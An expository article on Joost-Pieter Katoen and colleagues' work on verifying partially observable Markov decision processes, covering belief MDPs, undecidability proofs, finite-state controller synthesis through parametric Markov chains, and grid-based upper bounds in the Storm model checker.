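# Joost-Pieter Katoen's work on verifying POMDPs and synthesizing finite-state controllers

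## What it means to verify an agent that cannot see the full state

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent whose actions have random outcomes and who sees only part of its surroundings. The agent might be a robot whose sensors cannot tell two corridors apart, or a doctor who has to choose a treatment before the diagnosis is certain. Åström introduced the model in 1965. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lists collision avoidance, treatment planning and spoken dialogue among its uses. Most work on these uses aims to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that performs well. Verification means proving that a policy reaches its goal with at least a stated probability, or that no policy can cause harm with more than a stated probability.

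Joost-Pieter Katoen, a computer scientist at RWTH Aachen University, has worked on such proofs with Sebastian Junges, Tim Quatmann, Alexander Bork, Nils Jansen and others. His field is model checking, in which a program exhaustively tests a model of a system against a precisely stated requirement. He wrote *Principles of Model Checking* with Christel Baier. According to his profile at the Leopoldina, the German science academy, he has held his Aachen chair since 2004, and his team developed Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems.

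Katoen explains his motives in the interview *Let's Talk AI with Joost-Pieter Katoen* (Katoen and Steffen, 2025). He says that he is not an AI expert, but that AI components in robots, cars and satellites must be free of unexpected and dangerous behaviour, and that formal verification can help to analyse them. His example is a robot that has to find the exit of a labyrinth using as little energy as possible without hitting the other robots in the room. According to the University of Twente's *making uncertain software predictable*, Katoen objects to relying on simulation for probabilistic programs because nobody knows when to stop simulating and because simulation guarantees nothing under extreme conditions. These objections also apply to POMDPs, where simulation has the further limitation that it runs one policy at a time, while a claim about every policy covers infinitely many.

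### States, observations and policies

A POMDP extends the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent sees the full state. An MDP has a set of states, including one start state, and a set of actions. For each state $s$ and action $\alpha$, it specifies the probability $P(s,\alpha,s')$ of moving to each state $s'$. Transitions may also carry rewards or costs. A policy chooses the actions, and may use randomness and the full history so far. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens next, so the model becomes a Markov chain.

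A POMDP adds to an MDP a finite set of observations and a function $O$ that assigns one observation to each state. In state $s$, the agent sees only $O(s)$, which several states may share. States with the same observation must offer the same actions, since otherwise the agent could use the available actions to distinguish them. The policy must make the same choice after any two histories with the same sequence of observations and actions, because the agent cannot tell them apart.

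Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis*, point out that an agent in an MDP needs no memory to achieve the best probability of reaching a goal, because the current state contains everything relevant. In a POMDP, the best policy may need the whole history, however long. A computer cannot store a rule of unlimited size, so much of the work deals with finite-state controllers (FSCs), which have finitely many memory nodes. An FSC picks an action, perhaps at random, based on its current node and the current observation, and then moves to a next node. A controller with $k$ nodes is called a $k$-FSC, and a 1-FSC has no memory.

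A small example, modelled on one in Bork, Katoen and Quatmann (2022), *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs*, shows how memory can increase an agent's expected reward. States $s_0$ and $s_1$ look alike to the agent, and the run starts in $s_0$. Action $a$ moves the agent from $s_0$ to $s_1$ with probability 1/2 and otherwise changes nothing. Action $b$ ends the run, with a reward of 1 from $s_1$ and 0 from $s_0$. An agent that could see the state would play $a$ until it reached $s_1$, then play $b$ and receive a reward of 1.

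The actual agent sees nothing change, so it has to guess when to stop. If it plays $a$ exactly $n$ times and then $b$, it earns $1-(1/2)^n$ on average, which is 0.75 for $n=2$ and about 0.999 for $n=10$. The average can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, because every policy either stops too early in some runs or never stops, and an agent that plays $a$ forever earns nothing.

A deterministic controller with $k$ nodes can count to at most $k-1$ before it plays $b$, so it earns at most $1-(1/2)^{k-1}$. A controller can use randomness instead of counting. If a controller with a single node, and therefore no memory, plays $b$ with probability $p$ at every step, its expected reward $v$ from $s_0$ satisfies $v=(1-p)(\tfrac12+\tfrac12 v)$, which gives $v=(1-p)/(1+p)$. With $p=0.01$, $v$ is about 0.98.

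### Beliefs

There is another way to summarise a history. The agent can keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in. Suppose the belief is $b$, the agent plays $\alpha$, and it then observes $z$. Its new belief in each state $s'$ is

$$b_{\alpha,z}(s')=\frac{[O(s')=z]\cdot\sum_{s} b(s)\,P(s,\alpha,s')}{P(b,\alpha,z)}$$

The bracket equals 1 if $s'$ has observation $z$ and 0 otherwise, so states that contradict the observation get probability 0. The sum is the probability of reaching $s'$. The denominator is the total probability of observing $z$, and dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

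In the two-state example, the agent starts out certain that it is in $s_0$. After one $a$, its belief is 1/2 on each state. After a second, half of the probability left on $s_0$ moves to $s_1$, so the belief is 1/4 on $s_0$ and 3/4 on $s_1$. The denominator is 1 throughout because the observations give the agent no information. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) has an example in which the denominator matters. An action leads back to the start with probability 1/5, to a second state with probability 3/5, and with probability 1/5 to a third state that looks the same as the second. If the agent sees that it has left the start, its belief is divided by the probability of that observation, 4/5, and becomes 3/4 on the second state and 1/4 on the third.

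The belief MDP recasts the POMDP as a fully observable model whose states are beliefs. Action $\alpha$ leads from $b$ to $b_{\alpha,z}$ with probability $P(b,\alpha,z)$. The agent always knows its own belief, so this is an ordinary MDP, and its best value equals that of the POMDP. Each belief has only finitely many successors, but the belief MDP is usually infinite because new beliefs keep appearing. In the two-state example, every further $a$ halves the probability of $s_0$ and so creates a new belief. Algorithms for finite MDPs cannot run on an infinite belief MDP until it is reduced to a finite one.

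### Two questions and the bounds that answer them

A designer wants to know whether some controller reaches a goal with probability above a threshold $\lambda$, while a safety analyst wants to know whether every policy keeps the probability of a bad event at or below $\lambda$. Junges's overview *Analysis for POMDPs* divides the research the same way, and adds that proving the absence of a controller means investigating the infinite belief MDP.

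Both questions depend on how $\lambda$ compares with the best value over all policies. For the analyst, "best" means best for whoever is trying to cause the harm. Methods seldom compute this value exactly, and instead prove a lower and an upper bound on it. The lower bound can show only that the value is at least $\lambda$, and the upper bound only that it is at most $\lambda$.

| Proved so far | Does some controller reach the goal with probability above λ? | Does every policy keep the risk at or below λ? |
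|---|---|---|
| Lower bound above λ | Yes | No |
| Upper bound at or below λ | No | Yes |
| λ at or above the lower bound and below the upper | Open | Open |

Any single policy gives a lower bound on the best achievable value, because the best policy does at least as well. An upper bound is harder to find, since it has to hold for every policy. When the aim is to minimise a cost, a single policy gives an upper bound instead, and the lower bound is harder to find.

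In the nine-state example from Bork and colleagues' 2020 paper, the best memoryless policy reaches the target state with a probability of about 0.58. A policy that begins with a different action and then behaves without memory reaches it with probability 0.639. The maximum probability is therefore at least 0.639, which violates a risk limit of 0.6. Some policy reaches 0.65. No policy reaches 0.7, but searching for policies could not have established this upper limit.

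### Seeing everything, and discounting the future

One way to simplify the analysis is to ignore the partial observability and let the policy see the state. For a fully visible MDP, an algorithm can compute the maximum probability of reaching a given set of states in polynomial time. This probability is an upper bound for the POMDP, because an agent with more information can always ignore it. If the bound is below the allowed threshold, the system is safe.

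An all-seeing adversary may succeed only by using information the agent doesn't have. Bork and colleagues use the game Mastermind to explain why this often makes ordinary MDP verification too pessimistic. A player has to guess a secret code, and one who can read it wins at once, so an analysis that allows this doesn't show how hard the code is to guess. In their benchmarks, the worst-case probability for a model called Nrp is 1 with full visibility and 0.12 without it. For another model, Crypt, it is 1 with full visibility and 0.2 without it. An analyst who relied on the full-visibility figures would reject a system that may be acceptable.

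The gap isn't always large. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) model a children's game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. Hiding the trees doesn't reduce the players' chance of winning, since they can keep count of what they have picked. If somebody secretly steals fruit before the game begins, the best winning probability is 0.66574 for players who see the trees and 0.65986 for players who don't. For a designer, the error is in the opposite direction, because the figure for full visibility may be higher than any real controller can achieve.

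Capping the adversary's memory makes the problem smaller but does not remedy the pessimism. The proof then covers only attackers whose memory stays within the cap, and a real intruder's memory may exceed it.

The other simplification is discounting. A discounted objective multiplies a reward earned after $t$ steps by $\gamma^t$, for some factor $\gamma$ below 1. Fijalkow and colleagues note that most applications of POMDPs use either discounting or a fixed number of steps. Discounting has a real computational advantage: rewards far in the future shrink geometrically, so an algorithm can ignore everything beyond some point and still approximate the value as closely as anyone likes. (Deciding exactly whether the value exceeds a threshold remains impossible in general.)

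Discounting is a defect in safety analysis because it shrinks the weight of later failures. With $\gamma=0.9$, a failure that is certain to happen after 100 steps counts as a risk of about 0.00003. Discounting also changes which strategy looks most dangerous. If the reward of 1 in the two-state example stands for a successful break-in, waiting $n$ steps has a discounted value of $0.9^n(1-(1/2)^n)$, which peaks at 0.638 when $n=3$. The analysis therefore gives a risk of 0.638, based on an intruder who stops waiting and tries to break in after three steps, but an intruder who waits longer can get in with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

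Katoen and his co-authors work mostly with indefinite-horizon properties, which are the probability of ever reaching certain states or the total reward collected on the way, with no discounting and no limit on the number of steps.

### Why no algorithm settles every case

The threshold question for these properties is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in finite time for every POMDP. As Fijalkow and colleagues recount, Madani, Hanks and Condon showed that no algorithm can approximate the best reachability probability for all POMDPs, even to within 1/3. Condon and Lipton had earlier shown that telling values above 2/3 from values below 1/3 is undecidable.

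The usual intuition is that the best policy may depend on an unlimited history. Fijalkow's *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* (2017) makes this precise with a short proof that needs only blind agents, which observe nothing. A policy for a blind agent amounts to a list of actions, called a word in automata theory.

The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem. Given two dictionaries that each translate every letter into a string of zeros and ones, the problem is to decide whether some word has the same translation under both. No algorithm can do this for all pairs of dictionaries. The next step is to build a blind POMDP from the dictionaries. A simple machine can read a binary string and succeed with probability equal to the string's value as a binary fraction. A hidden coin flip decides whether the machine reads the first translation, with value $x$, or the second,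 with value $y$, in which case success and failure are exchanged. The overall success probability is $\tfrac12x+\tfrac12(1-y)$, which equals 1/2 exactly when the translations agree.

To turn "exactly 1/2" into a threshold, the proof multiplies this machine's success probability $q$ by $1-q$. The product reaches 1/4 only at $q=1/2$, so an algorithm that could tell whether some word reaches 1/4 would solve Post's problem. With small adjustments, the same holds for telling whether some word succeeds with probability above 1/2.

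The last step widens the gap, which rules out approximation. A hidden fair coin sends the agent into a left or right room. Each time the agent plays a word with success probability $q$, it stays in the left room with probability $q$ or in the right room with probability $1-q$, and otherwise returns to the start. A final check counts the left room as a win and the right room as a loss. If $q=0.6$, then after ten plays the odds of left against right are $1.5^{10}$, about 58 to 1. More plays per round make these odds arbitrarily high, and enough rounds make it almost certain that at least one round ends with the agent still in a room. So if any word succeeds with probability even slightly above 1/2, the value of the new POMDP is 1. Otherwise, the value is at most 1/2. No algorithm can tell these cases apart, so none can approximate the value with any useful accuracy.

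This result concerns POMDPs in general and does not rule out success on particular ones. Storm computes upper and lower bounds that are always correct, but they are not guaranteed to meet. Some related problems are easier in general. An algorithm can decide whether a policy reaches the goal with probability 1, and can approximate how well an agent can avoid bad states. The problem becomes intractable when an adversary is trying to reach those states. Fijalkow and colleagues also prove that approximation works for every POMDP in which the current state, the action and the next observation determine the next state. The two-state example falls outside that class because taking $a$ in $s_0$ can lead to either state with the same observation.

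Another approach is to limit the controller instead of the model. If the number of memory nodes is fixed, the only unknowns are finitely many probabilities. These can serve as the parameters of a Markov chain, and algorithms can decide whether suitable values exist.

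## Finding a controller with a fixed amount of memory

In a controller with $k$ memory nodes, the unknowns are the probabilities of each action and of each next node. *Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs Using Parameter Synthesis* (2018) showed that tools built for a different kind of model can search for these probabilities. Junges and Jansen wrote the paper with Ralf Wimmer, Tim Quatmann, Leonore Winterer, Katoen and Bernd Becker.

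The other model is the parametric Markov chain (pMC), whose transition probabilities are polynomials in unknown parameters. Engineers use pMCs when, for example, they don't yet know how often a component fails. An instantiation gives every parameter a value. It is well defined if the result is an ordinary Markov chain, where the transition probabilities from each state are non-negative and add up to 1.

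### From a POMDP to a parametric chain

The method has five steps:

1. Choose $k$.
2. Pair every state $s$ of the POMDP with every memory node $n$. The pairs $\langle s,n\rangle$ are the states of the pMC.
3. For each observation $z$ and node $n$, introduce a parameter $p^{z,n}_{\alpha}$ for the probability of playing action $\alpha$, and a parameter $q^{z,n}_{\alpha,n'}$ for the probability of then moving to node $n'$.
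4. Search for parameter values that make the chain meet the requirement.
5. Read the controller off these values.

States with the same observation share their parameters. Without this sharing, the solver could choose different behaviour in two states that the agent cannot tell apart, and nobody could build the resulting controller. The transition probabilities of the pMC are

$$P_k(\langle s,n\rangle,\langle s',n'\rangle)=\sum_{\alpha}P(s,\alpha,s')\cdot p^{z,n}_{\alpha}\cdot q^{z,n}_{\alpha,n'}\qquad\text{with } z=O(s).$$

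One action and one next node need no parameter of their own, because they receive whatever probability the others leave over.

In an example from the paper, the controller plays action $a_1$ with probability 0.5. This action leads to a particular next state with probability 0.6, and the controller then stays in its current node with probability 0.5. The chain makes the combined move with probability $0.5\times0.6\times0.5=0.15$. If the controller's two probabilities are unknowns $p$ and $q$, this probability becomes $0.6\,p\,q$. Products of unknowns are awkward for solvers, so the method can replace $pq$ with a single parameter, the probability of playing $a_1$ and staying in the node, and still cover the same controllers.

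The correspondence theorem of Junges and colleagues states that, for any POMDP and any $k$, the Markov chains that come from well-defined instantiations are exactly those that come from $k$-FSCs. To check a controller, a model checker therefore only has to analyse an ordinary Markov chain, without accounting for partial observability.

An observation with $m$ available actions needs $k(m-1)$ parameters for the actions and $km(k-1)$ for the memory. With four actions, the sum is 3 parameters for $k=1$ and 248 for $k=8$. A POMDP with observations $Z$ and action sets $A(z)$ has $O(|Z|\cdot k^2\cdot\max_z|A(z)|)$ parameters in total, so doubling the memory roughly quadruples the number of unknowns.

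A designer can reduce the number of parameters by restricting how the memory works. In a counter, for instance, each node can lead only to itself or to the next one. For a maze in which the agent had to reach its goal at an expected cost of at most 5.2, a full four-node controller had 219 parameters and took 93 seconds to find, while a four-node counter had 81 parameters and took 7 seconds. However, the best controller of a given size may not be a counter.

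The translation also works in reverse for simple pMCs, in which every transition probability is a constant, a parameter $p$ or $1-p$. Each parameter becomes an observation, and every state that uses the parameter offers the same two actions, one for $p$ and one for $1-p$. This direct translation can fail for more complicated pMCs. If $p$ appears in one state with two outgoing transitions and in another with three, the two states would need the same observation to share $p$, but they have different numbers of actions. Any POMDP can be rewritten so that its pMC is simple, by adding auxiliary states that split a choice among many actions into a series of two-way choices. Finding a $k$-FSC is therefore as hard as finding parameter values for a simple pMC, up to a polynomial factor.

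### One parameter in the two-state example

In the two-state example, a memoryless controller has a single parameter. If $p$ now stands for the probability of playing $a$ (to carry on) instead of $b$ (to stop), the formula for its expected reward becomes

$$v=\frac{p}{2-p}.$$

The reward is 1/3 for $p=0.5$, about 0.82 for $p=0.9$ and about 0.98 for $p=0.99$. At $p=1$ the formula gives 1, but the true reward is 0 because the agent never stops.

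Such jumps always go downwards, because the probability of reaching a goal can jump only when a transition's probability falls to 0 and cuts some state off from the goal. Junges and colleagues use this to prove that if any $k$-FSC reaches the goal with probability above $\lambda$, then so does some $k$-FSC that gives every available choice a positive probability. A solver can therefore leave out the values 0 and 1 and work out in advance which states have no path to the goal.

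The same shortcut would be wrong if the requirement were to keep a probability low. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between waiting and entering a forbidden state. If it enters with any positive probability at each step, it will enter eventually, so only a controller that never chooses to enter is safe. Junges and colleagues instead define safety as reaching a goal without first passing through a bad state, and their theorem covers this definition.

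A deterministic controller with $k$ nodes earns at most $1-(1/2)^{k-1}$, so it needs seven nodes to beat the memoryless controller with $p=0.99$. The memoryless controller is slower, taking 100 steps on average to play $b$, while the seven-node one plays it at step 7. A two-node controller can combine the two approaches by always playing $a$ first and then behaving like the memoryless one. It earns $1/(2-p)$, which halves the memoryless controller's shortfall from 1.

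### Solving for the parameters

Particle swarm optimization tries many instantiations at once and moves them towards the best ones found so far. A model checker evaluates the resulting Markov chain for each instantiation. The chain can have millions of states, but Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022) say in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* that the method is efficient only up to roughly ten parameters.

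Convex optimization makes more use of the chain's structure. The equations for the chain's values contain products of parameters and unknown values, which make the problem non-convex and hard to solve directly. The method replaces these products with simpler expressions that are accurate near the current guess, solves the simplified problem and repeats from the new solution. A later version runs a model checker after every round and keeps the new parameter values only if they improve the result. According to Jansen and colleagues, it can handle hundreds of thousands of states and tens of thousands of parameters.

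They demonstrate it on a satellite that must avoid collisions with probability 0.995 by switching between 36 orbits. Finding a memoryless policy took about 20 seconds. Finding a policy with memory size five, on a model of 288,000 states, took about five minutes. The trajectories of this second policy were about half as long on average.

Both methods search for a good controller, and their failure to find one proves nothing. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver can also prove that there is none. For the two-state example and a threshold $\lambda$, it would look for numbers that satisfy

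$$0<p<1,\quad v_0=p\left(\tfrac12v_0+\tfrac12v_1\right),\quad v_1=p\,v_1+(1-p),\quad v_0>\lambda.$$

The answer is exact, but the approach seldom copes with more than a few parameters.

Another option is to compute a closed form such as $p/(2-p)$, which gives the result for every controller at once. Tools do this by eliminating the chain's states one by one. The formula can become very large. Jansen and colleagues give a chain with $n+2$ states whose solution, $(1-x_1)(1-x_2)\cdots(1-x_n)$, has $2^n$ terms when multiplied out. In the 2018 experiments, the closed form for memoryless controllers of a network model had about a million terms and took 464 seconds to compute.

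Parameter lifting, which Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues introduced in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016), proves a bound for a whole region of parameter values. It first gives each state its own copy of every parameter, so a parameter can take different values in different states. The best and worst cases then occur with each copy at one end of its range, so each state has a finite set of choices and the model becomes an ordinary MDP. In one of Jansen and colleagues' examples, a parameter $y$ between 0.4 and 0.7 appears in two states, and the MDP uses 0.4 in one and 0.7 in the other. Although $y$ must have the same value in both states of the original model, the MDP's maximum of 47/60 still proves that the true probability never exceeds 4/5.

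If the bound is too loose, the method splits the region into smaller ones, where the copies cannot differ as much, and tries again. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, and Jansen and colleagues recommend the method for at most about 15 parameters unless the parameters interact little. For a POMDP, giving each state its own copy amounts to letting the agent see the state. Over the full range of parameters, lifting therefore gives roughly the same bound as a fully observable analysis, and only splitting improves on it. This helps to explain a 2018 result that looks impressive, a one-second proof that no eight-node controller for a loading task could cost less than 10.5, which was also the best cost with full visibility.

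### What the 2018 experiments found

The experiments had a time limit of 30 minutes. Grid(4), a model with 17 states and three observations, shows how quickly extra memory slows the search. The task was to reach a target at an expected cost of at most 4.15.

| Memory nodes | Parameters | Particle swarm | Convex optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | No such controller exists | No such controller exists |
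| 2 | 15 | 7.4 s | 11 s |
| 4 | 63 | Timed out | 64 s |
| 8 | 255 | Timed out | 700 s |

Every two-node controller is also an eight-node controller with six unused nodes, so the searches for larger controllers had at least as many solutions to find, but they were slower because they had more parameters to set. It therefore makes sense to start with one node and add more only when the result isn't good enough.

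A two-node controller came close to the best possible result on this model. PRISM-POMDP, which places no limit on memory, took 1,038 seconds to show that the optimal cost lay between 3.97 and 4.13. SolvePOMDP, which also has no memory limit, found a value of 4.13 in 0.4 seconds, faster than convex optimization. On the network model, which has 2,729 states, both of these solvers timed out, while convex optimization took 43 seconds to find a memoryless controller with a cost of at most 10.

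Neither search method was consistently better. Convex optimization did better with the larger controllers for Grid(4), but it timed out on every version of the maze, where particle swarm often succeeded. Particle swarm was also erratic. It found a four-node controller for the maze with a cost of at most 5.2, but timed out when the cost limit was 15, which the first controller would also have met. These timings are now mainly of historical interest, since later solvers handle far larger problems.

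### Sets of controllers, and proofs that none exists

A solver returns exact probabilities, but a real device may implement them only approximately. A permissive controller allows for this because it is a set of $k$-FSCs that all meet the requirement. This set corresponds to a region of parameter values in the pMC. For example, if the two-state agent has to earn more than 0.8, every $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99 works, so a device stays correct if its $p$ drifts within this range.

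Junges and colleagues propose finding such a set in two steps. First, sample some instantiations to find a promising region, then prove that the whole region satisfies the requirement. They leave the choice of good candidate regions to future work. The proof can use either parameter lifting or SMT, and which works better depends on the model. Jansen and colleagues compare the two on a one-parameter model of a randomized protocol for five processes. Lifting settled 64% of the parameter range within milliseconds but only another 2% in the rest of an hour, while SMT settled at least 99% within 15 seconds. Lifting did better on a circuit model with two parameters.

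The same tools can prove that no $k$-FSC meets a requirement. In the Grid(4) experiments, lifting took less than a second to prove that no memoryless controller has a cost below 5. This bound applies only to memoryless controllers, and a controller with two nodes has a cost of at most 4.15. A designer can use such a result to decide that a device needs more memory, but it does not prove that an attacker with more memory would fail.

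Proofs for larger $k$ are also much harder to obtain. For the maze, lifting proved in three seconds that no memoryless controller has a cost below 10, but an attempt to prove that no two-node controller has a cost below 5 timed out.

### How hard the problem is

Fixing $k$ makes the problem decidable, but it remains hard. Junges, Katoen, Guillermo Pérez and Tobias Winkler (2020) proved in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals (ETR) when the threshold is "at least" or "at most" $\lambda$. The ETR problem is to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Completeness means that the controller problem can be written as such a system, and that any such system can be turned into a controller problem of similar size. The class ETR lies between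 NP and PSPACE.

The equations for the two-state example show the first direction. For the second, Jansen and colleagues use the polynomial $y-2x^2y$. To ask whether it can reach 1/2 for probabilities $x$ and $y$, one first rewrites it without negative coefficients:

$$y-2x^2y=2(1-x)xy+2(1-x)y+2(1-y)+y-2.$$

Adding 2 and dividing by 8 turns the coefficients into probabilities, and the question becomes whether

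$$\tfrac28(1-x)xy+\tfrac28(1-x)y+\tfrac28(1-y)+\tfrac18y\;\ge\;\tfrac{5}{16}.$$

The left-hand side is the probability of reaching a goal in a pMC. The chain first picks one of the four terms, with its coefficient as the probability, then takes one step for each factor in that term. It has no loops, and its only parametric probabilities are $x$, $y$, $1-x$ and $1-y$. Even very simple pMCs are therefore hard to solve. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a compendium of ETR-complete problems, includes the problem for pMCs without loops.

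For strict thresholds, such as "above $\lambda$", the 2020 paper proves only that the problem is NP-hard. It also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of parameters is fixed. The difficulty thus comes from the number of parameters rather than the number of states. This fits the experiments Junges and colleagues reported in 2018, where the number of states had only a minor effect on the running time.

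### Following the gradient

Exact methods fail on large numbers of parameters, so Heck, Spel, Junges, Joshua Moerman and Katoen used gradient descent, a method from machine learning, in *Gradient-Descent for Randomized Controllers under Partial Observability* (2021). It repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that improves the result fastest. To find that direction, the method fixes the current parameter values and solves a system of linear equations for the chain's values, then another system of the same size for the derivative with respect to each parameter. This avoids computing the closed form and differentiating it, which would take too long.

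In the two-state example, the derivative of $p/(2-p)$ is $2/(2-p)^2$, which is always positive, so each step moves $p$ towards 1, where the reward drops to 0. The method avoids this by restricting every parameter to a range that excludes 0 and 1, and moving it back to the edge of the range if a step takes it outside. If the search stops at a local optimum that doesn't meet the requirement, it restarts from a random point.

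Heck and colleagues got the best results from a version that uses only the sign of each derivative and keeps some momentum from earlier steps. It was always faster than particle swarm and often at least ten times faster than convex optimization, although convex optimization did better on a rock-sampling task. The benchmarks may have favoured this version, because in many of them the best value for most parameters lay at the edge of the range (570 of 794 parameters in one refuelling model), which steps of a fixed size reach quickly. The largest maze, with 61,000 states and 29,749 parameters, still exceeded the two-hour limit.

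### Choosing what the agent can observe

All these methods take the agent's sensors as given. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (Zvizdenco, Bosquetti and colleagues, 2026) uses parameter synthesis to choose the sensors as well. It builds on work by Konsta and colleagues, who asked whether an agent with a limited number of distinct observations can keep its expected cost below a threshold. This problem is undecidable in general but decidable for memoryless policies.

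The encoding adds a second kind of parameter to the pMC. A variable $y_{s,o}$, which must be 0 or 1, determines whether state $s$ produces observation $o$, and $x_{o,\alpha}$ is the probability of choosing action $\alpha$ after observing $o$. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the sum of $y_{s,o}\cdot x_{o,\alpha}\cdot P(s,\alpha,s')$ over all observations and actions. In a three-by-three grid with the goal in the bottom-right corner, an agent that always knows its position needs 2.25 steps on average. With only two sensors, on the squares above the goal, the agent can achieve the same average by moving down when a sensor detects it and right otherwise.

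Zvizdenco and colleagues made the SMT approach about 1,000 times faster, partly by encoding the sensor choices as true-or-false variables instead of real numbers. They then developed a faster method that first finds the best actions for an agent with full visibility, then groups states that have the same best actions and tries ways of merging these groups into observations. This method solved problems with more than 100,000 states, but only when the agent could have enough observations to perform as well as it would with full visibility. With one observation fewer, the largest grid they solved was seven by seven.

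They also tried using gradient descent to evaluate sensor layouts with randomized memoryless controllers, but few parameters had a non-zero gradient, so the search had little guidance. They instead used Storm's belief analysis, which doesn't require the designer to choose the number of memory nodes in advance.

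## Proving a bound that holds for every policy

In 2020, Alexander Bork, Junges, Katoen and Quatmann published a method for proving that no policy, however much memory it uses, reaches a bad state with more than a certain probability. The method replaces the belief MDP with a finite MDP in which the highest probability of reaching a bad state is at least as high as in the belief MDP. An ordinary model checker then computes this probability for the finite MDP, which gives an upper bound for the POMDP.

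### Why a weighted average is a safe estimate

Let $V(b)$ be the highest probability of reaching a bad state from belief $b$. For any fixed policy, the probability from $b$ is the average of the probabilities from the individual states, weighted by $b(s)$, so it is a linear function of the belief. $V$ takes the best policy at each belief, which makes it the upper envelope of many linear functions, and such an envelope is always convex. If $b$ is a mixture of other beliefs $b_1,\dots,b_m$ with weights $w_1,\dots,w_m$, convexity means that

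$$V(b)\;\le\;\sum_i w_i\,V(b_i).$$

Suppose an intruder can try only one of two doors, exactly one of which is unlocked. If the intruder believes that the left door is unlocked with probability $p$, the best chance of success is $\max(p,1-p)$, which is 1 when the intruder is certain and 1/2 when $p=1/2$. The belief $p=1/2$ is an equal mixture of the two certain beliefs, so the inequality gives a bound of 1, which is correct but very loose.

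The right-hand side is the intruder's chance of success if somebody first draws one of the beliefs $b_i$ at random, with the given weights, and tells the intruder which one it was. Extra information can't hurt the intruder, so the estimate is never too low. The estimate also stays valid if the values of the $b_i$ are overestimates, so an algorithm can work with upper bounds at finitely many beliefs.

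### From infinitely many beliefs to a grid

Bork and colleagues choose these beliefs with a scheme Lovejoy introduced in 1991. For each observation, the user or the program sets a resolution $\eta$, and the grid contains the beliefs whose probabilities are all multiples of $1/\eta$. With two states and $\eta=2$, the grid beliefs are $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$. Freudenthal triangulation divides the space between grid points into triangles, or their counterparts in other dimensions. Every belief lies in one of these cells, and the corners of that cell are the belief's neighbours. The belief $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$, for example, lies between $(1,0)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, with weights 1/3 and 2/3.

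The neighbours are easy to compute even with many states. Take the belief $(\tfrac12,\tfrac16,\tfrac13)$ and $\eta=2$:

1. Add up the probabilities from each position to the end and multiply by $\eta$, which gives $(2,1,\tfrac23)$.
2. Round down to $(2,1,0)$. This is the first corner.
3. Add 1 to the entry with the largest remainder, here the third, to get the next corner, $(2,1,1)$. With more non-zero remainders, continue in order of size.
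4. Reverse the first step to turn the corners back into beliefs, here $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$ and $(\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12)$.

The remainders also determine the weights, which are 1/3 and 2/3 in this case.

The states of the finite MDP are the grid beliefs. If the agent plays $\alpha$ in grid belief $b$ and observes $z$, its exact new belief $b_{\alpha,z}$ may lie off the grid. In that case, the MDP moves to a neighbouring grid belief chosen at random according to the neighbours' weights, so the probability of observing $z$ and moving to neighbour $b'$ is $P(b,\alpha,z)$ times the weight of $b'$.

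The two-state example from the first section produces the beliefs $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, $(\tfrac14,\tfrac34)$, $(\tfrac18,\tfrac78)$ and so on. With $\eta=2$, the belief $(\tfrac14,\tfrac34)$ lies halfway between $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$, so the MDP moves to each of those two with probability 1/2. The infinite sequence becomes a loop among three beliefs. The agent in this MDP learns when it has reached $s_1$ and can then play $b$, so the bound is 1, which is also the best value that real policies can approach.

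The coarsest grid contains only the beliefs that are certain of one state. Every jump then reveals the state, so the result is the fully observable MDP. Finer grids reveal less, but their size grows quickly. Ten states with the same observation give 715 grid beliefs at $\eta=4$ and 293,930 at $\eta=12$. Storm creates only the grid beliefs it reaches while exploring from the initial belief.

Norman, Parker and Zou (2017) warn in *Verification and control of partially observable probabilistic systems* that a higher resolution can even make the bound worse. In the two-door example, the belief $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ is on the grid at resolution $\eta=2$, and its bound is exactly 1/2. At $\eta=3$, it lies between the grid points $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$ and $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$, and the bound rises to 2/3. By default, Storm starts at a resolution of 3 and doubles it when refining, which keeps all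 the old grid points.

### Cutting off the exploration

Even a grid can contain too many beliefs to explore. The second approximation is a cut-off, which stops the exploration at a belief $b$ and estimates its value from the fully observable MDP:

$$U(b)=\sum_s b(s)\cdot V_{\mathrm{MDP}}(s).$$

Here $V_{\mathrm{MDP}}(s)$ is the highest probability of reaching a bad state from $s$ for an agent who can see the state. The finite model moves from $b$ directly to a bad state with probability $U(b)$, and otherwise to a harmless state where the run stays forever. The program computes $V_{\mathrm{MDP}}$ only once, on a model no larger than the POMDP, so cut-offs take little computation.

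Cut-offs can give a useless bound because they assume that the agent sees the full state from the cut-off point on. If seeing the state would guarantee success, the estimate is simply 1. Cut-offs also work poorly when beliefs keep changing by smaller and smaller amounts, because no finite exploration reaches the limit. The grid solves this second problem by merging nearby beliefs, so Bork and colleagues combine the two techniques.

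### Building, checking and refining

The procedure runs in a loop:

1. Set the initial resolution and compute the values for full visibility.
2. Explore the grid beliefs breadth-first from the start. At each one, either add its successors or cut off.
3. Model check the resulting MDP to get an upper bound for the whole POMDP.
4. Stop if the bound is at or below the threshold $\lambda$. Otherwise, refine the model and go back to step 2.

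The bound is valid after every round, so a user can stop at any time. The same procedure gives a lower bound on a minimum cost.

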